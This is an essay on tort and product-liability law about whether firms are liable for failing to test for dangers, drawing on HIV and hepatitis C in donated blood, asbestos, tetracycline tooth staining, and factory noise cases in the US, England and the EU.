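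In July 1983, Stanford University's blood bank began using another surrogate test, which measured the balance between two kinds of white blood cell. Over two years it screened 33,831 donations and discarded 586. When the bank later tested stored samples for HIV, it found the virus in about 11 of the discarded donations. Stanford had discarded some fifty sound donations for every infected one, but the total loss was under 2% of its supply. The Institute of Medicine reported that the discards may have protected 33 patients, since a bank usually divides each donation among three. Few other banks could have used the test, because it required costly equipment that Stanford's laboratory already had for its research.

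### Why patients had to prove negligence

None of this would have mattered much under strict product liability, but most state legislatures had barred such claims against blood banks by passing blood shield statutes. Miller traces these statutes to a 1954 New York case, *Perlmutter v. Beth David Hospital*, in which the court treated a transfusion as part of a medical service and not as a sale. Legislators believed that lawsuits would make blood scarce and expensive.

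Colorado's statute is typical in leaving a blood bank liable only for negligence or wilful misconduct. It also defines due care partly as the use of "available and proven scientific safeguards". The word "proven" helps a bank that wants to wait, because a surrogate test may be available for years before anybody proves that it works. New Jersey's courts also rejected William Snyder's strict liability claim before his trial.

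Miller explains why negligence was then hard to prove. Most courts held blood banks, like doctors, to a professional standard of care, and the banks followed standards written by their own associations. A patient therefore had to show that a bank had departed from the industry's own rules. Snyder avoided this difficulty by suing the association that wrote the rules.

### The association that never touched the blood

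Snyder had open-heart surgery in Paterson, New Jersey, on 23 August 1984 and received platelets from the Bergen Community Blood Center. The donor had HIV. Snyder learned of his infection in 1987 and later developed AIDS. By the end of the case, every defendant except the American Association of Blood Banks had settled or been dismissed.

After an eight-week trial, the jury found the association negligent for not recommending surrogate testing. It rejected Snyder's two other complaints, that the association should have recommended asking donors directly about their risks and letting patients choose donors from their friends and family. It found the association 30% responsible, which made its share of the damages $405,000.

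Judge Pressler's opinion in the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division's *Snyder v. American Ass'n of Blood Banks* (1995) reviewed unusually specific evidence on causation. Bergen's officials testified that they would have used the test if the association had recommended it. The donor had the hepatitis antibody in 1994, and Snyder's experts thought the same test would probably have been positive ten years earlier, though the defence experts disagreed. The jury also had an easier question than in *Simmons*. It had to decide whether the association's negligence had increased Snyder's risk and was a substantial factor in his infection, so a test with a detection rate below 50% would not automatically have defeated his claim.

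The association argued that it owed Snyder no duty because it had neither collected nor supplied the blood. Justice Pollock, writing for six of the New Jersey Supreme Court's seven judges, disagreed. Patients cannot check a donor's blood, and the association had encouraged them to trust its standards. It inspected and accredited its members, and when the state renewed licences, it accepted the association's inspection reports in place of its own. Bergen's director called the association's standards "basically the Bible of the blood center". The association also objected that the science had been inconclusive in 1984, but Pollock held that a duty arises from "the foreseeability, not the conclusiveness, of harm".

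Without this ruling, it might have been impossible to hold anybody responsible for the decision. Bergen could say it had followed the standards of its profession, and the association could say it had only given advice. The ruling may not reach much further, though, because a trade body that publishes optional guidance has less control over its members, and a claimant would struggle to prove that those members would have followed better advice.

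### The case for protecting standard-setters

Justice Garibaldi dissented. She accepted that the association owed patients a duty, but only to act in good faith. Nobody could have sued a government agency for negligence over the same decision, and the association was doing work that the state would otherwise have had to do. She worried that the unpaid volunteers on its committees would stop writing standards if a jury could punish them for an honest mistake in a difficult debate.

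Her best evidence was that no state or federal agency, and no other country, had required surrogate testing. A senior federal health official wrote in June 1983 that experts generally considered the core test unsatisfactory. The agreement among American agencies is weaker evidence than it appears, because the association helped bring it about. Its representatives sat on the committees that advised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that licenses blood banks, and the Institute of Medicine concluded that industry had used the main committee to get policies that suited it. But the association's influence in Washington does not explain why other countries did not require testing either.

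Garibaldi also argued that when a body recommends a good test, most of the benefit goes to patients, but under ordinary negligence the body pays for a bad decision. It may then become too cautious and recommend every proposed test, or stop making recommendations. She acknowledged that the association also had the opposite incentive, since its members saved money when it decided against a test. That is a strong reason not to give it complete immunity, and she did not propose to.

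Snyder might have won even under her rule, because a jury could have read Bove's remark about buying time as a sign of bad faith. The majority refused to order a new trial on bad faith. The association had never asked for one on that ground, and Pollock thought a retrial would be unjust to "a plaintiff with so tenuous a hold on life".

### Can a whole profession be careless?

In May 1983, Susie Quintana had surgery in Cortez, Colorado, for a gunshot wound and received infected plasma from United Blood Services. She sued the blood bank. At trial, the judge told the jury to measure the bank against the standards of its own industry. He also barred her experts from testifying that those standards were too low, and the bank won.

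The Colorado Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It agreed that a professional standard applied but, quoting Hand on the tugboats, refused to let a profession decide the limits of its own liability. Under its ruling, a jury starts by presuming that the profession's standard is reasonable. A patient can rebut the presumption with expert evidence that the standard is "unreasonably deficient" because it omits readily available precautions that would protect patients substantially better. If she persuades the jury, it considers all the evidence about what the bank should have done; otherwise, the profession's standard is conclusive.

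This is a sensible compromise between *Helling*, where the judges themselves condemned a medical practice, and complete deference to custom. It also suits an inaccurate test. According to the trial evidence, surrogate tests identified 66% to 88% of infected donors and wrongly rejected 2% to 5% of sound blood. A jury that hears such figures can ask whether the protection was substantial without having to decide whether the test was good in an absolute sense.

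Two years later the family of a woman known as Jane Doe relied on *Quintana* in a claim against the Red Cross, and lost without a trial. She had received blood donated on 12 January 1984. In *John Doe, et al. v. American National Red Cross* (1994), Judge Motz of the US District Court for the District of Maryland found almost no evidence that omitting the core test was negligent at that date. Only Stanford had adopted a surrogate test by then, and it used a different one. One of the family's experts, Dr Marcus Conant, had chaired a California task force that declined to recommend surrogate testing in September 1983. The judge considered the worries about cost and supply legitimate, and held that an industry must have time to resolve such worries before a court can say it "unduly lagged".

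The dates explain part of the difference from *Snyder*. Between January and August 1984, several banks in northern California adopted the core test, and researchers announced that they had isolated the virus. But Quintana's donor gave blood in April 1983, earlier than the donors in the other two cases, and the Colorado judges still wanted a jury to hear her experts. Snyder's jury also saw the association's private correspondence, whereas Judge Motz had no evidence that the banks were acting in bad faith.

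Judge Motz was right that evaluating an uncertain test takes time, but the banks did not need much. A San Francisco blood bank studied the core test in about three months. It doubted that the test would clearly help, yet adopted it in May 1984 to reassure patients. The Institute of Medicine found no sign that anybody had systematically compared the conflicting studies during the debate. When the FDA's advisers discussed the test in December 1983, industry representatives proposed a task force to study it further, which an internal memo at one plasma company called a "delaying tactic". A bank that spends a year studying the test has a much better answer to a negligence claim than one that spends the year repeating that the evidence is inconclusive, when it could have helped to produce better evidence.

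## Asbestos and factory noise: hazards that industry could have measured

The blood banks had a test available and argued about whether it was good enough. The companies that made asbestos insulation had never tested its effect on the workers who handled it, and they later told courts that the danger to those workers had been unforeseeable. English knitting companies had a better excuse when workers sued them for hearing loss, because an official code treated the noise in their factories as acceptable.

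### A manufacturer's duty to test

Clarence Borel installed asbestos insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until 1969. At the end of a working day he blew dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls". He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates believed that it dissolved in the lungs. In 1969 doctors diagnosed asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and a year later they found mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. He sued eleven manufacturers but died before the trial. Six of them were still in the case when it was tried.

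The manufacturers argued that they could not have foreseen the danger until about 1968. Doctors had accepted by the mid-1930s that asbestos dust caused disease, but the early cases came mostly from textile factories. The first large survey of insulation workers, in 1945, found only three cases of asbestosis in Navy shipyards and described the work as relatively safe. But 95% of the men had done the work for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty-five years to appear. In 1965 Selikoff and his colleagues published a study of 1,522 members of an insulation workers' union. Almost half had signs of asbestosis, and over 90% of those with more than forty years' experience had abnormalities.

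The jury found for Borel's widow, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict in *Clarence Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973). Judge Wisdom held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert. They had to keep up with scientific discoveries and test their own products, with research in proportion to the danger. None of the six manufacturers had examined how its insulation affected the workers who installed it, or checked whether those workers breathed more dust than the limit that a body of industrial hygienists had recommended since 1947.

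The medical literature alone might have decided the case, since the manufacturers' own expert agreed that asbestosis was a recognised danger in the 1930s. But a company that had read the journals could still have believed that insulation workers, unlike textile workers, breathed too little dust to be harmed. The duty to test rules out that excuse, because only measuring the workers' dust exposure and examining their lungs could show whether the belief was true, and a manufacturer had no right to wait for someone else to do so.

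Borel's claim was that the manufacturers had sold insulation without a warning. Their failure to test was not a separate claim, but the duty to test helped to establish what they should have warned him about. This made causation easier to prove than in *Simmons*, where the patient had to show that a blood test would probably have detected the problem in her own pregnancy. A survey of insulation workers only had to show that the trade was dangerous, even if it did not detect Borel's own disease. The remaining question was whether a warning would have changed what he did, and he had testified, "If I had known I would have gotten out of it."

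Damages totaled $79,436. Borel could recover them only in strict liability, because the jury found that his own carelessness had contributed to his illness, which defeated his negligence claim. Yet Judge Wisdom acknowledged that the two standards are essentially similar in a case about warnings, since a seller has to warn only of dangers it could reasonably have foreseen.

### Dangers that nobody could have found

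Nine years later, in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court went further and refused to let asbestos companies argue that the danger had been undiscoverable. Workers in six cases had asked the court to strike out that defence before trial. The court assumed that the companies' account of medical history was correct and still ruled against them.

Justice Pashman relied first on the usual argument that makers can spread the cost of injuries through their prices. The companies replied that nobody can include an unknown hazard in a price. Pashman answered that a company can insure against the chance that its product will turn out to be dangerous and include the premium in the price.

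His second argument was that scientific knowledge, which the companies treated as outside their control, depended partly on how much they had spent on research. A defence of ignorance would therefore be most useful to an industry that had done little research. This is a good reason to distrust the defence, but rejecting it may do little in practice to encourage research. A judgment in 1982 could not change what anyone had studied in the 1930s, and managers today may not worry much about claims that will arrive after they have retired.

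Pashman also doubted that a jury could decide what had been knowable. He defined a danger as knowable if a scientist could have discovered it with the tests available at the time, even if no scientist had. But he argued that if manufacturers had spent too little on research in earlier years, fairness would require the jury to work out what they would have known if they had spent the right amount. That question is nearly unanswerable. Whether the available tests could have revealed a danger is a much more manageable question, and the jury in *Borel* had answered a very similar one.

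The New Jersey Supreme Court retreated in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Lederle had begun selling the antibiotic Declomycin in 1959. Carol Ann Feldman's father, a doctor, gave it to her repeatedly from the autumn of 1960, when she was a baby, until the end of 1963, and her teeth turned grey. Justice Schreiber wrote that a warning about an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing". He held a manufacturer responsible for what it knew and for what it should have known from information that was "reasonably available or obtainable".

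The experts disagreed about when Lederle could have obtained that information. Feldman's expert thought the company should have begun investigating in 1956, when a study showed that this class of drug accumulated in the growing teeth and bones of mice. Lederle's expert said that only controlled studies could have settled the matter, and that permanent teeth developing in 1959 would take two and a half years to come through. Tests on children could therefore hardly have given an answer before 1962. But tests on animals were quicker, and an article in October 1961 reported that the drugs harmed developing teeth in young laboratory animals.

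For the last year of Feldman's treatment, the court did not need to decide what a test would have shown, because in November 1962 Lederle had proposed to the FDA a warning about tooth discoloration on all its drugs of this class. The FDA left Declomycin out because there was little clinical evidence about that drug. Lederle added the warning to Declomycin only in December 1963, after eight doctors had complained. The court ordered a new trial and required Lederle to prove that the information had been unavailable, because the manufacturer is the expert and often does the testing.

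Schreiber confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances rather than overruling it, and in *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986) the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey held that asbestos manufacturers still could not use the defence against a strict liability claim. New Jersey thus had one rule for asbestos and a more lenient one for most other products. It is hard to justify this difference by what science could have discovered, because the court in *Beshada* had assumed that the danger of asbestos was undiscoverable too.

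### The Restatement and the state statutes

The American Law Institute adopted a position close to *Feldman* in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Under comment m to section 2, a seller is not liable for failing to guard against unforeseeable risks, but it must carry out reasonable testing before it markets a product, and the law charges it with knowledge of what that testing would have revealed. Unlike *Feldman*, the comment places the burden of proof on the claimant, who must show that manufacturers knew or should have known of the risk.

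State statutes differ on what "state of the art" means and on what a manufacturer gains by meeting it:

- In New Jersey, the defence concerns technical feasibility. As the New Jersey Courts' *Charge 5.40D-4*, a model jury instruction, sets out, a manufacturer is not liable for a design if no practical and technically feasible alternative would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function.
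- Missouri's statute concerns knowledge. It gives a complete defence to a strict liability claim over a missing warning if the manufacturer proves that nobody could reasonably have discovered the danger when the product went on the market.
- Colorado and Indiana give the manufacturer a presumption that its product was not defective if it conformed to the state of the art. Colorado's statute expressly distinguishes the state of the art from industry standards.

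These differences matter to a manufacturer that skips a test because its competitors do. It can hardly use Missouri's defence if the test was reasonable and would have revealed the danger. In Colorado, it cannot gain the presumption just by showing that nobody else in the industry ran the test. Under New Jersey's design statute, the issue is whether a safer alternative was feasible, so a test matters less there unless it would have helped identify one.

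### How English judges date the duty

The anaesthetist in *Roe* was not liable because his profession did not yet know about invisible cracks. Noise is a harder case, because people had known for more than a century that loud noise causes deafness, but for much of that time employers and workers accepted the danger as part of the job. A court therefore has to decide when employers should have stopped accepting the danger, as well as when they should have known about it.

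English judges start from *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968). A factory worker had died of cancer after years of contact with oil. The company's doctor knew of the risk but had neither warned the men nor arranged regular medical examinations, and Mr Justice Swanwick held the company liable. Lord Mance quotes his summary of the law in the UK Supreme Court's *Baker (Respondent) v Quantum Clothing Group Limited (Appellants) and others* (2011). Under that summary, an employer may follow an established general practice unless it is "clearly bad". Where knowledge is developing, the employer has to keep reasonably up to date and must not be too slow to apply what it learns. An employer with greater than average knowledge of a risk may have to take greater than average precautions.

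Mr Justice Mustill applied this to deafened shipyard workers in *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984). He asked when a reasonable employer would have identified the problem, found and tried a solution, bought ear protectors and persuaded the men to wear them. A new type of ear protector had reached Britain in 1951, but he thought it too harsh to call employers negligent from then, and he rejected 1973 as far too late. He chose 1963, when the Ministry of Labour published the booklet *Noise and the Worker*, after which "there was no excuse for ignorance". Effective ear muffs and a protective wool were also available by then.

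Mustill applied the same standard to employers who had not looked for information. Industry practice influenced what a reasonable employer would find out but did not settle the matter, and a court should be slow to blame an employer "for not ploughing a lone furrow". On this approach, an employer's constructive knowledge depends partly on how much other firms try to find out.

### Noise between 85 and 90 decibels

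The workers in *Thompson* had faced excessive noise, and their employers had offered them no protection. The claimants in *Baker* worked in the knitting industry of Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire, where the noise was lower and the law less settled. The government's 1972 Code of Practice set a limit of 90 decibels, adjusted for the human ear's sensitivity, over an eight-hour day. Each increase of 3 decibels doubles the energy of a sound, so 90 decibels carries about three times the energy of 85. The Code included a warning that keeping to the limit would not necessarily remove all risk, because some people's hearing is more easily damaged.

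An employer who wanted to know the size of that risk needed two things. One was a noise survey of the factory, and the other was a way of converting noise levels into expected hearing loss. The National Physical Laboratory published tables for this purpose in 1973, though they ran to 149 pages and were less accurate below 90 decibels. An international standard followed in 1975 and a British one in 1976. In December 1982 somebody at the hosiery company Pretty Polly copied some of the international figures into a memorandum:

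| Years of exposure | Workers at risk of hearing damage at 85 decibels | At 90 decibels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 10% |
| 20 | 6% | 16% |
| 40 | 10% | 21% |

Mrs Baker started work in a factory in Sutton in Ashfield at fifteen. From 1971 to 1989 she was exposed to noise at or just above 85 decibels, which slightly damaged her hearing. At trial, Judge Inglis valued her injury at £5,000 but dismissed her claim. He found that employers could have discovered the risk by research, and that neither cost nor difficulty was a good reason for not offering ear protection, but he thought it too demanding to expect an ordinary employer to ignore clear official guidance. None of the employers had asked which of their workers were at risk or how great the risk was, but because of the Code this failure was not a breach.

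Inglis thought the Code remained an acceptable standard until a government consultation paper of 1987 made the terms of a new European directive generally known. He also allowed two years to put protection in place. As Lord Mance read the judgment, the duty therefore began on 1 January 1990, when new noise regulations came into force. That was after the years covered by Mrs Baker's claim.

Inglis found that two employers, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, understood the risk by the beginning of 1983, so their duty began earlier than other employers', in 1985. Courtaulds, a large textile group, had set up a noise committee, and in 1983 its legal department and medical officer recommended ear protectors for anyone working in noise of 85 to 90 decibels. It had also opposed a European proposal for protection at 85 decibels because of its cost.

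The Court of Appeal preferred earlier dates throughout. It also read the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to keep workplaces safe "so far as is reasonably practicable", as stricter than negligence. The UK Supreme Court restored Inglis's dates by three votes to two.

| Claim | Trial judge and Supreme Court | Court of Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, ordinary employer | 1 January 1990 | January 1988 |
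| Negligence, Mrs Baker's employer | 1 January 1990 | Late 1983 |
| Negligence, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly | Start of 1985 | Late 1983 |
| Factories Act | Same as in negligence | January 1978 |

The date from which an employer is liable in negligence depends on when it should have accepted the need to act and how long it then needed. The Court of Appeal allowed six to nine months for taking action because it thought employers must already have known which of their workshops were too loud. Lord Mance disagreed, because the Code called for a survey only where noise might exceed 90 decibels, so an employer below that level had no duty to measure it. The Code therefore excused those employers from finding out about the risk as well as from acting on it.

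Lord Dyson, who also allowed the employers' appeals, said that following a code would not be a defence if interested parties had lobbied to weaken it, if everybody in the field had become apathetic, or if the code had fallen behind the science. He found none of these in *Baker*, where an expert committee had written the Code and the science had barely changed. The lobbying exception would fit the blood banks better, since their own association wrote the standards and their representatives advised the regulator.

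### The dissents

Lord Kerr would have held the employers negligent from the late 1970s. He reasoned that an employer who relied on the Code had to accept its caution too, and should have looked out for better information about the minority at risk. The minister who introduced the Code had called it "a blueprint for action", and Kerr remarked that it was certainly not a blueprint for inaction. Once the British Standard appeared in 1976, the employer could have calculated how many of its workers were likely to lose some hearing, as Inglis did years later.

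Kerr was especially critical of the noise consultants' evidence. One consultant had always advised clients that 90 decibels was the relevant level, but he agreed that he was telling them how to comply with the Code, not how to avoid foreseeable harm. Kerr thought the obvious question for an employer to ask was how to avoid that harm.

The majority had good evidence of normal practice at the time. No witness knew of any employer who had used the tables to predict the risk to its own workforce. A factory inspector had measured 89 decibels at Pretty Polly in 1975 and recommended nothing. Lord Mance added that an employer could not work out from the tables what limit to set. In the British Standard, forty years at 86 decibels added about 6 percentage points to a sixty-year-old's chance of significant hearing loss, 85 decibels added 5, and 84 added 4. If employers had to act on any measurable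 risk, the limit would have been about 80 decibels, which hardly anybody proposed at the time.

An employer could compare the risk with the price of ear protectors even though, as that argument shows, the tables supplied no natural cut-off. If each case of hearing loss is valued at £5,000, as Inglis valued Mrs Baker's, an extra risk of 5% comes to £250 for each worker over forty years, or about £6 a year. That is a modest sum to weigh against supplying protectors and persuading people to wear them, so the answer was less obvious than Kerr suggested. But Inglis had found that this burden did not excuse employers, and Kerr's conclusion follows more naturally from that finding than the majority's does.

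Both dissenters also disagreed with the majority about the Factories Act. The majority judged whether a workplace was "safe" by what a reasonable employer would have thought at the time. Lord Clarke thought that "safe" had its ordinary meaning, which did not depend on foresight, and that the employer had to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. He observed that opinion about acceptable risk had changed since 1970 but the science scarcely had. On his reading, an employer who had never measured the noise would have had to justify that failure, whereas in negligence the worker had to prove that the employer should have measured it.

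### Does the law reward ignorance?

Courtaulds had investigated noise, and its duty to protect its workers began five years earlier than that of competitors that had not. Guy Warwick, a small clothing company in the same litigation, had never carried out a noise survey, and there was no evidence that anybody there knew about the Code, so its duty began on the later date. Inglis admitted that it was unattractive to treat companies with safety departments worse than those that "wallow in relative ignorance", but he thought this was inevitable if liability depends on what each employer understood.

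Lord Mance wanted to remove part of this penalty. He thought the law should not punish Courtaulds for forming a stricter opinion than other employers about a publicly known risk when it had discovered no new facts. Lord Dyson replied that a company which concludes that its workers need protection should provide it. Lord Mance's view did not win a majority, so the earlier date stood. Even his rule would have left a company worse off for running a test, though, because he accepted that an employer whose extra diligence produces "relevant fresh knowledge" should meet a higher standard.

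The economist Steven Shavell analysed the general problem in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). In an invented example, a company thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its product has a hidden defect that will cause £10 million of harm. A test costing £100,000 would reveal the defect, and the company could then remove it for £1 million. Testing and removing any defect found has an expected cost of £300,000 and avoids an expected loss of £2 million, so it is worthwhile. But if the company is liable only for dangers it knows about, it can avoid both the £300,000 expected cost and any liability by not testing.

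Strict liability without a knowledge defence solves this problem, because the company expects to pay £2 million if it does not test. Constructive knowledge should do the same in negligence, because the company then gains nothing by skipping a reasonable test.

How well this works depends on whether victims can prove what the test would have shown. In the example, testing is cheaper for the company if victims would succeed more than 15% of the time without the test. The figure is higher for a company with a long history of sales. Suppose the defect, if it exists, has already done another £5 million of harm, and a positive result would give the earlier victims the proof they need. The expected cost of testing rises to £1.3 million, and testing is cheaper only if victims would otherwise succeed more than 43% of the time. An asbestos manufacturer in the 1950s, with decades of sales behind it,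 had this kind of reason not to test.

*Baker* shows a different weakness in the doctrine of constructive knowledge, which covers only what a reasonable company would have found out. The majority held that a reasonable employer could rely on the Code without asking about the risk below its limit, so the doctrine gave ordinary employers no reason to investigate that risk.

Companies have other reasons to test. A company that finds a danger and deals with it promptly escapes liability for later injuries, and Courtaulds could have avoided the earlier date by protecting its workers in time. Insurers also want to know what they are insuring. In 1983 Midland Insurance surveyed noise at the factory where Mrs Baker worked and suggested ear protection in any area above 87 decibels, although this would not have applied to her.

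### When only the defendant could have run the test

Proof is easiest when outsiders can run the test. Selikoff could study insulation workers through their union, without the manufacturers' permission, and his results suggested what an earlier survey might have found. A noise survey needs access to the factory, but outsiders can sometimes reconstruct the result, as Inglis did for Mrs Baker's workplace. Proof is much harder for a new drug before its launch, because only the manufacturer has it. The same is true of an unreleased AI model, which only its developer has.

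If such a manufacturer never runs the test, there may be no result, and whoever has the burden of proof is likely to lose. *Feldman* puts that burden on the manufacturer, which has to show that it could not reasonably have obtained the information, while comment m puts it on the victim, who has to persuade a court what a test that nobody ran would have shown. *Feldman* is therefore a better answer to the argument about ignorance when the defendant controls the evidence, although a manufacturer that acted reasonably may be unable to prove that a test would have found nothing.

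Neither rule helps a victim who cannot prove that the product caused the illness. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that this requirement is manufacturers' main incentive not to test. The causes of asbestosis and grey teeth are fairly clear, but a common cancer may have dozens of possible causes, and the manufacturer may be the only one with a reason to pay for research that would connect it to one chemical. Constructive knowledge establishes what the manufacturer should have known about its product, but it does not prove that the product made a particular person ill. Wagner proposed easing the victim's burden of proving causation when a manufacturer has not done a minimum of safety testing. That would make failing to test expensive, but it would also make some companies pay for illnesses that their products did not cause,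 so much would depend on how clearly the law defined the minimum.

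## Hepatitis C in donated blood and the European development-risk defence

In *Feldman*, New Jersey's highest court let a drug company avoid strict liability if it could prove that information about the danger was unavailable. Europe adopted a similar but narrower defence in the 1985 Product Liability Directive, which introduced strict liability for defective products. The main English case on the defence concerns hepatitis C. Doctors knew that transfusions were spreading the disease long before anyone could tell which bags of blood carried it.

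### The wording of the defence

The Directive was a response to thalidomide. As Izquierdo Grau recounts in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (2024), the drug went on sale in Germany in 1957, doctors prescribed it to pregnant women for nausea, and 4,000 babies were born with malformations. The European Commission's first draft, in 1976, made manufacturers liable even for defects that science could not have revealed. The European Parliament proposed an exception for such defects in 1979. Governments disagreed, so the final text included the defence but allowed each country to leave it out.

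An injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Under Article 6, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect in all the circumstances, including its presentation, its expected use and the time when it went on the market. Article 7(e) excuses a producer who proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time of supply did not "enable the existence of the defect to be discovered".

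The producer therefore bears the burden of proof. The relevant date is when the producer supplied the product in question, so a company may have the defence for a unit sold in January but not for an identical unit sold in June.

Finland and Luxembourg left the defence out altogether. Spain excluded it for medicines and food, and France excluded it for products derived from the human body, including blood. In Germany, a separate 1976 statute makes drug companies liable for development risks in medicines. These exceptions remove the defence where producers would probably need it most, since a drug is more likely to have an undiscoverable danger than a simple product such as a ladder. The 1985 rules still govern older products, but a new directive replaces them for products marketed after 9 December 2026.

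### Whose knowledge counts

The United Kingdom implemented the Directive through the Consumer Protection Act 1987 but changed the wording of the defence. Under the Act, a producer has a defence if "a producer of products of the same description" could not have been expected to discover the defect. The Commission took the United Kingdom to the European Court of Justice, arguing that this turned strict liability back into negligence because a company could escape liability by showing that it had taken its industry's usual precautions.

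The court dismissed the Commission's claim in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997) because no British court had yet misapplied the provision and the Act required judges to interpret it in line with the Directive. But the court largely agreed with the Commission about what Article 7(e) means, in an account reproduced in Legal Guide's *Product Liability II*. The producer has to meet the most advanced level of scientific and technical knowledge in any industry. Its own industry's safety practices and its actual knowledge are irrelevant.

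Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court on the case, wrote that a manufacturer could not defend itself by showing that nobody else in its trade took the necessary measures. He argued that a risk is foreseeable if even one dissenting scientist thinks the product may be dangerous, because isolated opinions sometimes become the accepted view. This approach gives industry custom even less weight than Hand gave it in the tugboat case.

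The court added one limit, that the knowledge must have been accessible. Tesauro illustrated this with two studies of the same defect. A researcher at an American university publishes the first in an international journal in English. An academic in Manchuria publishes the second in Chinese, in a local journal that never leaves the region. Tesauro thought it unreasonable to hold a European manufacturer liable because of the second study.

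The exception is probably narrower now than in 1997 because, as Izquierdo Grau points out, machine translation has made it harder to plead ignorance of foreign research. Mr Justice Burton, the judge in the hepatitis C case, thought Manchuria a poor example if the region was well known for the product. He suggested a company's unpublished laboratory research as a better one, though he did not have to decide the point. His example makes sense for the company's competitors, but it would be perverse to let the company itself use the defence, since it has access to its own results.

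### The claim over infected blood

By 1975, researchers knew that some patients were catching a form of hepatitis other than A or B from transfusions. In May 1988, the American company Chiron announced that it had identified the virus responsible, now called hepatitis C. About a fifth of infected people clear it without treatment. Many others have few symptoms, but some develop cirrhosis, and some die. Another American company, Ortho, published details of a screening test in April 1989. The British blood services did not begin screening every donation until 1 September 1991.

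In *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (High Court, 2001), 114 patients sued the authorities responsible for donated blood in England and Wales. All had caught hepatitis C from blood they received on or after 1 March 1988, when the Consumer Protection Act took effect, and most had needed it for surgery or after childbirth. Six had died of liver disease by the time of the judgment. The claimants did not allege negligence. The United Kingdom had no equivalent of the American blood shield statutes, and the authorities conceded that blood was a product.

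The authorities argued that nobody is entitled to expect the unattainable. Blood specialists had long known that between 1% and 3% of donations might be infected, but they had no way to find the infected ones before there was a test. On this view, patients could expect only that the blood services would run every test that could reasonably be expected of them. The authorities added that they had to supply hospitals, so they could not withdraw blood from the market as a company might withdraw a dangerous toy.

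Burton rejected this argument and held that whether a producer could have avoided the risk is irrelevant to whether a product is defective. The Directive was meant to spare injured people an investigation into what the producer should have done. Burton had just heard more than twenty days of evidence about which tests were available and what they cost, and he concluded that considering those questions would amount to deciding whether the producer was at fault.

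His other reason, based on the structure of the Directive, is harder to answer. If a product could be found not defective because its risk was unavoidable, producers would hardly need the narrow defence in Article 7(e). Finland and Luxembourg would also have achieved little by abolishing that defence, since producers could still have relied on a broader one under Article 6, where the injured person has the burden of proof.

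Burton then compared the infected bags with the blood services' other bags. About 99 in 100 bags were safe, as the services intended, and he called the infected ones "non-standard" products. Such a product might not be defective if the public knew and accepted that some units were bad, much as people accept the dangers of alcohol. But the blood services had issued no warnings, and doctors rarely mentioned the risk unless a patient asked. The public was therefore entitled to expect uninfected blood, so the infected bags were defective.

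### A known risk in an unidentified bag

The authorities' remaining defence was Article 7(e), and its success depended on what "the existence of the defect" means. If the phrase refers to the defect in the particular bag, the defence was available until a test could detect the infection in that bag. If it refers to the defect in blood generally, the defence had been unavailable for years, because specialists everywhere knew that some donations were infected.

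Burton chose the second meaning. Once accessible knowledge shows that a type of product carries a risk, a producer who keeps supplying it cannot use the defence, even if it cannot tell which units are dangerous. The defence can cover an occasional flaw before anyone has discovered the problem, but not afterwards. He reasoned that the defence was meant to stop fear of unknown dangers from discouraging innovation, and that a producer can insure against a known danger.

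Two earlier European decisions had reached opposite results on very similar facts. In 1995, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) ruled on a mineral water bottle that had exploded and injured someone. The bottle had a hairline crack, which seven inspections using the latest technology had missed. The court held that the bottle was defective because consumers expect a bottle to have no damage, however microscopic, that could make it explode. It also rejected the producer's development-risk defence, because the danger of reusable bottles filled with fizzy drinks had long been known and a flaw is not a development risk merely because inspection cannot detect it.

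The Dutch case is usually cited as *Hartman v Sanquin*, although Burton called it *Scholten*. A patient had received blood from a donor who had caught HIV very recently. The blood service had screened the donation, but the standard test does not detect a new infection for some time. The service put the risk of such an accident at one in a million. In February 1999 the Amsterdam court held that the blood was defective, because the Dutch public was entitled to expect blood free of HIV. The patient still lost, because a newer test for the virus's genetic material was not yet practical for screening and the court therefore allowed the development-risk defence.

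In both cases, experts knew of the danger, but no practical check would have revealed it in the item that caused the harm. The German decision is the better authority because it came from a supreme court that addressed the difference between known and unknown risks. Burton could not tell whether anyone had raised that difference in the Amsterdam case.

The Directive's wording can still be read to support the Dutch result. Under Article 7(b), a producer escapes liability if "the defect" probably did not exist when it supplied the product, and there "the defect" seems to mean a defect in the individual item. Burton acknowledged the force of this comparison. An Australian court had also excused a seller of oysters infected with hepatitis A because, although the general risk was known, nobody could have detected the virus in those particular oysters. But the Australian statute referred to discovering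 "that defect", which Burton thought fitted the seller's argument better than the Directive's wording did.

### When the tests should have begun

These rulings were enough to decide the case, but Burton also considered what would follow if a higher court disagreed with him. He asked when the public was entitled to expect blood services to start testing. He declined to use the *Bolam* test, under which support from a responsible body of experts would have protected the authorities. The Infected Blood Inquiry, a later public investigation, said that under his approach a measure that would reduce the risk should be taken "unless the disadvantages outweigh the advantages". This is close to Hand's formula, but Burton weighed the evidence and made the decision himself, without hindsight, rather than asking whether the authorities' decision had been reasonable.

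Two surrogate tests were available before anyone had identified the virus. One measured ALT, a liver enzyme that is often raised in people with hepatitis, but also in people who are obese or have been drinking. The other was the hepatitis B core antibody test, which most American blood banks had refused to use to screen blood for AIDS. Research at the time suggested that the two tests together would catch about 40% of infected donations. The table shows when some of the countries discussed in the judgment began testing.

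| Country | Surrogate tests | Direct test for hepatitis C |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | ALT from 1965 | By July 1990 |
| Italy | ALT from 1970 | Many centres October 1990, the rest August 1991 |
| United States | Both, starting in September 1986 | May 1990 |
| France | ALT from April 1988, core antibody from October 1988 | March 1990 |
| Japan | None | November 1989 |
| United Kingdom | None | September 1991 |

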